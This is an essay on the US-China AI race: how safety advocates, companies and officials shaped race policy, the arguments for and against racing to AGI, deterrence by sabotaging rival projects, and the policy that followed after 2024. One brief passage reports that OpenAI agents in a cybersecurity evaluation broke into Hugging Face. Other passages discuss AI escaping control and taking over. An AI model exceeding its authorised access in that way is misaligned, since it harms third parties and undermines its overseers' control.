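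The controls could even weaken compute governance. CNAS (2023), another Open Philanthropy grantee, warned that broad restrictions might erode the American position in chips and with it an important means of governing AI. Matheny had the same worry in 2019. If China learns to make its own advanced chips, no coalition of democracies can use the chip supply to enforce safety rules there. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* found in December 2026 that Washington had still not decided whether to enforce the controls firmly or trade them away.

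### Did Washington change the network?

Everything so far assumes that the network influenced Washington. One forum participant suspected that Washington had influenced the network instead, and that people became hawkish after spending time there. The participant thought it was damaging there to seem friendly to China, and especially hard to say that AI would be very powerful but that there was no urgent need to beat China to it. On this view, people who wanted officials to listen adopted a position that officials could accept, and the safety-funded experts' talk of a race would be an effect of the race climate rather than its cause.

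The dates partly support this. American fears of an AI race emerged in 2017, and the Commerce Department raised the question of AI export controls in 2018. CSET's first advice was milder than what the department was considering. Its people took a tougher position as they moved closer to power. They opposed chip controls in 2019 and were designing them by 2022.

But the scaling laws and GPT-3 arrived in the same years, and they could have changed the minds of people outside government. Amodei was working at AI companies when he moved from warning about a race with China in 2017 to wanting a clear lead in 2024. According to The Wire China, Biden's future officials were told during the transition to start on equipment controls, so the incoming administration may have picked experts who already agreed with it. Matheny had run IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, until 2018,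 so he was not a newcomer whose views could have been formed in Washington after 2019.

An expert who starts talking about an AI race to fit in with Washington officials may still make the idea more believable to other officials.

Private notes and emails from before and after people moved to Washington would help to separate these possibilities, since people may leave some of their views out of public papers. Researchers could run a cleaner test by comparing Horizon Fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, asking both groups about China before the selection and again two years later. If only the fellows became more hawkish, working in Washington probably changed their views. To test whether fellows influenced Congress, researchers could compare congressional offices that received a fellow with offices that asked for one and didn't get one. If members with fellows started calling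 for a race to AGI sooner than the others, the fellows probably contributed.

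## Which security arguments favour a race and which oppose one

People who present AI as a matter of national security make at least four arguments. They warn that terrorists and criminals could misuse it, that spies could steal it, that it would give one country power over all the others, and that nobody could control it. Only the third, the supremacy argument, gives a government a direct reason to build AGI before anyone else. The commission's AGI recommendation includes no measures against misuse, theft or loss of control, so it depends on the supremacy argument alone. The other three arguments support other policies, although each can become a case for racing if someone adds an assumption.

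### What each argument supports

In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could guide a similar group step by step towards a far deadlier biological weapon. Governments and companies could respond by training models to refuse such requests, checking who their customers are, guarding the most capable models and tracking advanced chips. None of these measures requires America to be ahead of China, which has as much to fear from a man-made pandemic.

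The misuse argument becomes closer to an argument for supremacy when officials count China among the actors that should be denied AI. Hendrycks and colleagues define "rogue actors" as terrorist groups and small pariah states, yet their example of chip smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends its chips on to China.

Warnings about theft are an argument for better security at AI companies, and they can also be an argument against a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and says that AI companies generally reach level two or three. At that level, a country that spends heavily to get ahead may have its model stolen by a rival. But an official who hears how much China would gain by stealing a model may conclude that America should build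 one sooner. Aschenbrenner called for tighter security and a bigger lead in the same essay.

The supremacy argument, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei made it, supports building advanced AI quickly and denying rivals the means to do the same.

Loss of control over an AI system threatens every government, including that of the country that built it. The danger is a reason for safety tests, limits that also bind rivals, and sharing safety methods even with an enemy. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues think governments have the same reason to share solutions to the alignment problem, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

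Officials also have more evidence of this danger than they had in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR described the incident in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026).

People who fear losing control of AGI have a reason to race if they think someone will build it anyway and their own side would be more careful. Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei all reasoned this way.

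### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known national security argument against a crash program. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both often encouraged competition with China.

One security argument against a race is that if the United States began a crash program for superintelligence, Chinese leaders would have a reason to stop it before it finished. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the superintelligence, and at America's mercy if they kept control.

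They would also have the means to stop the project. Spies could bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with a model's training, and hackers could make the training fail in ways that looked like ordinary bugs. If that didn't work, China could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centers. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground might take three to five times as long. A government that understood these risks would not start the project.

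Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and doesn't depend on a treaty. To keep it stable, they want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody bombs a data center used only for chatbots.

*Superintelligence Strategy* criticises the commission's proposal by name. It describes a compound in the American desert, easy to see by satellite, and argues that China would not wait for it to succeed. The commission had proposed contracts with existing companies and never mentioned such a compound, so the paper criticises a more dramatic plan than the one proposed. Still, the companies' largest data centres would be just as visible and about as vulnerable.

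The main objection is that this strategy still treats AI as a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They list possible "superweapons", such as a system that could find every nuclear submarine, and they recommend AI-enabled weapons and more American chip factories to keep the West competitive. An official who accepted all of this but doubted that China would dare to sabotage an American project could see a strong reason to race.

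There are good reasons to doubt that deterrence would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may make large projects much harder to hack, which would leave only missiles as a threat. They also expect better algorithms and chips to reduce the need for huge data centers, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Deterrence also requires both governments to know that a project would provoke an attack. A government that didn't understand this might provoke one by accident.

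Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they think war would be more likely if the rival were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They add that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it, but also less likely to guard against AI that escapes control. Advocates who persuade officials to take superintelligence seriously may therefore reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk of war.

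The deterrence argument can work without the supremacy claim. If Chinese leaders believed only that an American project would escape control, they would still have a reason to sabotage it, but no reason to build their own. Hendrycks and his co-authors kept the claim partly because they expect governments to believe it anyway. They warn that officials who fear defeat might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

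### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs that make a race seem necessary. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They then work out what else would follow if both were true.

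An American project makes war more likely, because a Chinese government that held these beliefs would see it as a threat to its existence. China would have no reason to attack if it hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then America would have no rival to beat. It would also have no reason to attack if the project stayed secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. If China held back because it expected to win anyway, the race would have to be close, and the Americans would have no spare time for safety.

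Losing control of AI also becomes more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or interfere, so a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap. Researchers would then have little time to replace control methods that had worked on weaker systems. If they lost control of a system that could defeat any army, it could defeat their own country's army too.

If the United States avoided both dangers, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier, and that a race to protect American democracy from China could therefore end it.

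This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who holds both beliefs. It is weaker against an official who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and only wants America to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept that aim but argue that staying ahead doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

### How much trust restraint requires

A supporter of racing can accept all these dangers and still say that America has no choice. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a careful government might reach that conclusion. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to less than 10 per cent would reverse their decision.

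Whether such an agreement could last depends on what each side gains by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country is better off racing whether or not its rival does. Katzke and Futerman think countries actually face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects its rival to do the same.

In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one ninth, so a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will.

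The table shows the same calculation for two sets of payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and for a version with an invented extra point for cooperation.

| Set of payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed to justify holding back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
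| Their revised payoffs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100%, and then only a tie |
| Revised payoffs plus a point for cooperation | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 50% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

The second row is a problem for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They say that only the order of their payoffs matters, and that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once doing so alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. But with that order, a country with the slightest doubt about its rival's restraint still does better by racing. Their case therefore depends on claims outside the revised payoffs: that restraint by one country makes the other less likely to race, that cooperation brings benefits of its own, and that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory.

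The most important number is the value of winning the race alone. Katzke and Futerman make it only a fifth of the value of mutual restraint, because the winner might be attacked, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Aschenbrenner would put it much higher, because he expects a country with a good lead to make its system safe. Breaking a treaty would then be very tempting, so inspectors would have to be nearly certain of catching it, whereas inspections could be far from perfect if Katzke and Futerman are right. They think inspectors could spot a superintelligence project by its enormous data centers, but concede that this would be harder if developers learned to spread the training across many sites.

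### Doubts about the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner would dominate. Suppose AI develops through 30 levels of ability. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To dominate, it would need a wide lead, which its rivals could prevent by stealing its model, copying its methods or sabotaging its data centers.

One objection is that an intelligence explosion could quickly open a wide gap between countries. They reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result, in which case no country would have the advantage. The objection has become more pressing since they wrote in 2025. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the growing role of AI agents in AI engineering was arguably an early stage of such an explosion.

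Supporters of racing often hope that faster progress will help researchers solve alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that alignment deals with only one of five catastrophic risks, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. People could still misuse an obedient system, start a war to stop a rival from getting one, disrupt society until it broke down, or gradually hand over power to machines. A race also weakens safety research, because a test that shows a model to be dangerous is of little use if no developer feels able to stop building it.

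These arguments come from a small group of authors. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the paper with Rendall, and Dung contributed to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), on how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The number of arguments is therefore not evidence of wide agreement, though the shared authorship doesn't make them worse.

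### How audiences respond

A careful argument against racing could still make its audience want to race. The most direct test of such messages is an experiment that GovAI, a research group with roots at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published in 2019 as part of a survey of American opinion. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

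- A senior National Security Council official said America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant losing some advantages. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the sample was 2,000 people, about 500 in each of the four groups, one of which read no article.

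Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent, which may not mean 27 percentage points. The official's call to stay ahead of China had little effect. This is some evidence that a security message can reduce support for an arms race, and that a nationalist one doesn't always increase it.

But the experiment can't isolate the effect of the race story, because all the participants had read that a race was beginning, even those given no article. The nationalist message may have added little to what they had just been told. It is also unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's didn't, since both mentioned a catastrophic war. The participants were members of the public, answering questions about military AI years before ChatGPT. There seems to be no similar experiment on officials, whose reactions matter more here.

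Recent polls measure what people think but not which messages changed their minds. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities wanted stricter rules at home but also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

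Other surveys fit this pattern. RAND reported a similar result in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of respondents called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Jones's Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) described a poll in which safety rules were more popular than staying ahead of China, but a coalition of artists' groups that campaigns on AI had commissioned the poll.

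*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, asked people to choose between regulations that differed in several respects. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant. The experiment didn't test messages about rivalry.

Most voters seem to want both safety and a lead, and to choose safety when a pollster makes them choose. So advocates can't easily defend the supremacy argument by saying that voters will accept safety rules only as part of a plan to beat China.

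### Speaking to officials about rivalry

Advocates of security framing can reply that officials, not voters, decide these matters, and that officials already think in terms of rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that voluntary pauses cannot change this. Military planners want some of the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. On this view, advocates who refuse to discuss China will have little influence, and officials will hear about China only from people who want to win a race.

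The usual answer is that the framing also affects China. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argues that "us versus them" talk wins government support for AI but also gives China a reason to join a risky race. If so, an advocate who uses this framing to persuade Washington to fund safety work could still leave the world less safe.

Officials may also combine a warning with what others tell them. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together with the story about China, these ideas became a strategy of stopping China from building AGI first. Many people who fear loss of control also say that AGI is near and could arrive suddenly, so they can supply the first two ideas without ever saying that anyone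 would gain dominance by building it.

The practical defence gives advocates a good reason to talk to officials about rivalry, but they can do so without endorsing the supremacy argument. They can say that China could steal an American model, that a crash program would make American data centers a target, and that a system nobody controls would threaten Washington as much as Beijing. An official will then ask what happens if China builds one anyway. Hendrycks and his co-authors would answer with sabotage, and Katzke and Futerman with inspections. An official who trusts neither will probably still want to race.

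## Race policy after 2024

The change of government in January 2025 offers a rough test of whether American policy on the AI race depended on safety advocates. Donald Trump's officials mostly rejected the advocates' views, and some came from companies that had campaigned against safety rules. The idea of a race should have faded when the advocates lost their access if it needed their support, but survived if rivalry with China and commercial interests were enough to sustain it.

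Race policy easily survived the change of administration, which is good evidence that outside pressure can sustain race policy in general. But the new officials changed the goal. The commission had wanted the United States to acquire AGI first, while the Trump administration mostly wanted the rest of the world to use American chips and software. The policy's survival is also better evidence of what sustains a policy than of what started it, since a policy can continue after the people who started it have left.

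### The new officials and DeepSeek's R1

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", as saying that R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

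Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after DeepSeek's release. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through middlemen in Singapore. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the episode made export controls look bad whether DeepSeek had managed without American chips or had got them despite the rules. The argument leaves out the weaker chips that Nvidia had sold to China legally.

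People mostly took R1 as support for what they already wanted. Sacks wanted fewer rules and Amodei wanted tighter chip controls. Neither responded by asking for a government AGI program, although the release of a strong Chinese model two months after the commission's report was an obvious occasion to revive the idea.

The day after the inauguration, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a private venture that planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers over four years. Investors would fund the data centers and the companies would own them. This weakened the practical case for the commission's multiyear contracts, since AI companies could apparently plan projects that large without them. Meanwhile, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

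Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AI progress has since made that claim hard to defend. He made it while working for an administration that constantly talked about beating China, so officials evidently didn't need to believe AGI was imminent to want some kind of race.

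Jacob Helberg's career supports the same conclusion. He moved from an advisory role on the commission to a senior post at the State Department. His February 2024 case for "technology dominance" had not mentioned AGI, so he could make the same argument in the new administration.

The test is imperfect because people with ties to AI safety kept some access. Amodei kept arguing for chip controls, and Ivanka Trump had recommended Aschenbrenner's essay before the election. Still, this group had much less influence over appointments than under Biden, and talk of an AI race didn't diminish.

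### Winning as adoption

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 with the words "Winning the Race" on the cover. Officials promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data center construction, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A stack here means everything from the chips to the models and the software built on them.

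This goal changes what a government should do about chips. In a race to build AGI first, each advanced chip sold to China helps the rival, but a country competing for the most users gains a customer when a Chinese developer depends on Nvidia.

According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to suggest selling China the leading American chips when officials asked for comments on their AI strategy in March 2025. Within months, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump to allow sales of the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20 and a few weeks later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

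Rivalry with China was about as intense in July as in March, so it can't explain the reversal. Lobbying is a better explanation, and the reversal is some of the clearest evidence that companies could change what "winning" meant.

The reversal also gives some support to the case against safety advocates. Liu argues that the rationale for cutting off China's chips weakens if AGI isn't the finish line, and officials who doubted that AGI was imminent did relax the controls. We would expect this if Biden's policy was influenced by a belief in imminent, decisive AGI, which safety advocates had helped to spread. But Trump's officials also had other reasons to relax the controls, including Nvidia's profits and their hopes for a trade deal.

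The new goal was at least as provocative to China. Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening claim of a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### What became of the recommendation

There is no public sign that Congress created or funded the AGI program, or that the Pentagon gave AI a DX rating. In the defence authorization act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but its job was to study the technology and advise on policy. Baird (October 2026) described Congress in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* as unprepared and far from agreeing with the president on what the government's role should be.

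The commission itself turned to other priorities in 2025. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal to merge the offices that run export controls and sanctions into one agency. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* also puts this first among the ten priorities, and reports that the commissioners adopted the document unanimously, as they had in 2024. On AI, the commissioners were worried about machines that China was already selling. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* says they wanted the Commerce Department to investigate whether Chinese firms were dumping robots on the American market.

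In 2026 the commissioners concentrated on data, chips and open Chinese models. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the AI stack "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the 30 recommendations without mentioning an AGI program. One recommendation would require independent security reviews before anyone used Chinese open models for critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Another would require exporters of advanced AI chips to China to show that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that America needed.

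By August 2026, Michael Kuiken, who says he proposed the AGI program, was the commission's vice chair. That month he told a reporter that the most important recommendation was for Congress to develop a national data strategy, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters report. He was impressed by how China had gathered and labelled industrial data and made it available to its companies. Such data could help someone build AGI, but he presented it as an economic asset.

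Other lawmakers also worried about adoption. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The committee compared them to Huawei's telephone equipment, which rural American carriers kept buying despite official warnings. Its main proposal was to "Build the American Alternative", meaning a competitive American open model.

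So the AGI program seems to have been one commissioner's idea at one moment, and didn't become a lasting demand of people who worry about China. This counts against the structural explanation for the choice of target, because if rivalry alone made officials want an AGI program, they should have kept asking for one while the rivalry continued. But advisory bodies often move to new subjects each year, and by 2026 private companies were spending so much on AI that Kuiken may have thought the government no longer needed to pay.

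### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", in a passage quoted by Scientific American. Days earlier, an Energy Department official told a conference that the administration saw the mission as "equivalent" to the Manhattan Project or the space race, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plans ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost US AI Development* (2025).

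Its purpose is to use AI for science. The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the original Manhattan Project, leads the work and hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. According to *White House Orders AI for Science*, government researchers will work with companies including Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI to train models on federal scientific data and use AI to design and run experiments.

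The order set no budget. By July 2026 the White House had announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese article that calls the mission the Manhattan Project of the AI age. The Energy Department had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, materials and quantum computing. Universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. For comparison, Phenomenal World expected four American technology companies to spend a combined $320 billion in 2025.

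| | Commission's 2024 proposal | Genesis Mission | Stargate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Acquire AGI before China | Double the productivity of American research | Build data centers for OpenAI |
| Money | Multiyear federal contracts, no sum named | More than $5 billion in federal commitments | Up to $500 billion planned, from investors |
| Control | Left to the executive branch | Energy Department | The companies |
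| Who does the work | AI, cloud and data center companies | Mostly universities and national laboratories, with company partners | The companies |

Genesis therefore has the commission's slogan and some of its likely contractors, but a different aim and far less money than a race to AGI would need. It may serve that race indirectly, because AI agents that can run experiments on government data could be a step towards more general systems, but the same could be said of most AI research.

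The only connection between the order and the commission's proposal is the Manhattan Project name, which Americans have applied to a wide range of efforts. Foreign officials may not realize how loosely Americans use it, and Chinese readers, including generals, could mistake a program of science grants for a new Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

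### The race argument against safety rules

Opponents of regulation soon used the story of an AI race with China against safety advocates' own proposals, as the campaign against California's SB 1047 had already done. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, but the veto is weak evidence that the warnings about China persuaded him, because his stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models.

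In 2025 the argument reached national policy. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In its comments on the administration's AI plans, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about the race. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

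In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters warned that America would lose the AI race without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The race argument can evidently lose even when most of the industry supports it.

The industry then turned to elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political action committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two committees of its own.

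*Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind these policies, that a country should give up safety oversight because the speed it gains will make it more secure. This makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies down a lot, and if getting ahead without rules makes a country safer. The article disputes the first condition by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. A country that abolished its safety rules to gain a few months' lead would therefore soon lose the lead as well.

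A short lead would still matter to someone who expected an intelligence explosion, as Aschenbrenner did, but that person would also have a stronger reason to want safety tests. Most of the politicians and companies making the race argument in 2025 either did not believe an intelligence explosion was imminent or did not say they did, so they could not defend their position that way.

These campaigns are strong evidence for the commercial explanation. The companies wanted things that safety advocates opposed, and they based much of their case on fear of China. It would be strange to blame the advocates for the companies' lobbying against the advocates' own bills. The advocates might have contributed to the belief that AI was powerful enough to matter so much, but in 2025 a company could make the argument just as well by pointing to jobs, exports and military drones.

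### Restraint in 2026

The administration's policy became less consistent in 2026. It reportedly postponed a federal AI safety order in May. In June, Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but officials still intervened in releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

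Officials widened the export controls in 2022 to hold China back, and their successors used such controls to halt an American company. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would have been reluctant to do that. But early access could also help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use new models sooner, so the June order doesn't prove that safety advocates had regained their influence.

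Race language continued alongside these restraints. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that members of both parties at a congressional hearing in June supported keeping America's lead over China. Rendall and colleagues note that Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September. That declaration is closer to the commission's idea of a decisive prize than anything in the talk of exporting American technology.

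That month the leaders of the main AI companies were warning of catastrophic risk and asking for regulation and a slowdown. Baird takes this as a sign that the debate over whether government should act is over, since industries rarely lobby for rules on themselves. She still wants any new policy to maintain America's lead. Trump preferred a voluntary pact, which technology executives signed after a White House summit. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a description of the pact as "morally binding", which presumably means no court could enforce it.

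By December, the debate about chip controls had returned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Krishnan and his colleagues had dismissed this idea, but Rhodium Group puts it at the centre of the debate. Safety writers had discussed it for decades, but by 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, which gave officials a simpler reason to take the idea seriously. Events could likewise have made AGI plausible to officials in 2024, even if safety advocates were the first to popularise it.

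Most people close to AI safety were not asking for a crash program. RAND's researchers proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises as spending money now to keep America's options open. It includes safety research, technology for verifying agreements, and plans to secure a geopolitical advantage. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is much further from a crash program. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that nobody can win a race in secret.

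### Words that outlast their authors

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the federal government. According to Politico, he wanted to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development. He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that in December some agencies were still writing "AI", and that Trump had called people who would not use the new term "the enemy".

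Bostrom made the word "superintelligence" famous as a name for something that might destroy humanity, and Trump now applies it to school competitions and chatbots. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said in December. He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

The White House's website for the policy, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with the claim that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence," which is a more ambitious target than the commission's. It says the rewards will go to whoever builds the largest "ecosystem", and it lists the Genesis Mission, faster permits for data centers, technology exports and education. None of these is a government program to build a superintelligent machine, so the site doesn't show that Trump adopted the commission's proposal.

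Word counts in federal documents are a poor measure of safety advocates' influence. The documents discussed superintelligence far more in late 2026 than in 2024, but that doesn't mean the advocates controlled policy. Officials stopped talking about AGI in 2025, yet some may have kept believing that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else, without knowing or caring where the idea came from.

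Later policy is limited as evidence about the 2024 proposal. Trump's officials showed that they could want a race without prompting from safety advocates, but the race they preferred was for customers. If the commission had been responding only to the same pressures, it would more likely have asked for exports and fewer rules. Its proposal also reflected a belief that AGI was close and worth acquiring first. In 2024, that belief could have come from safety advocates, AI companies or the evident progress of the models.
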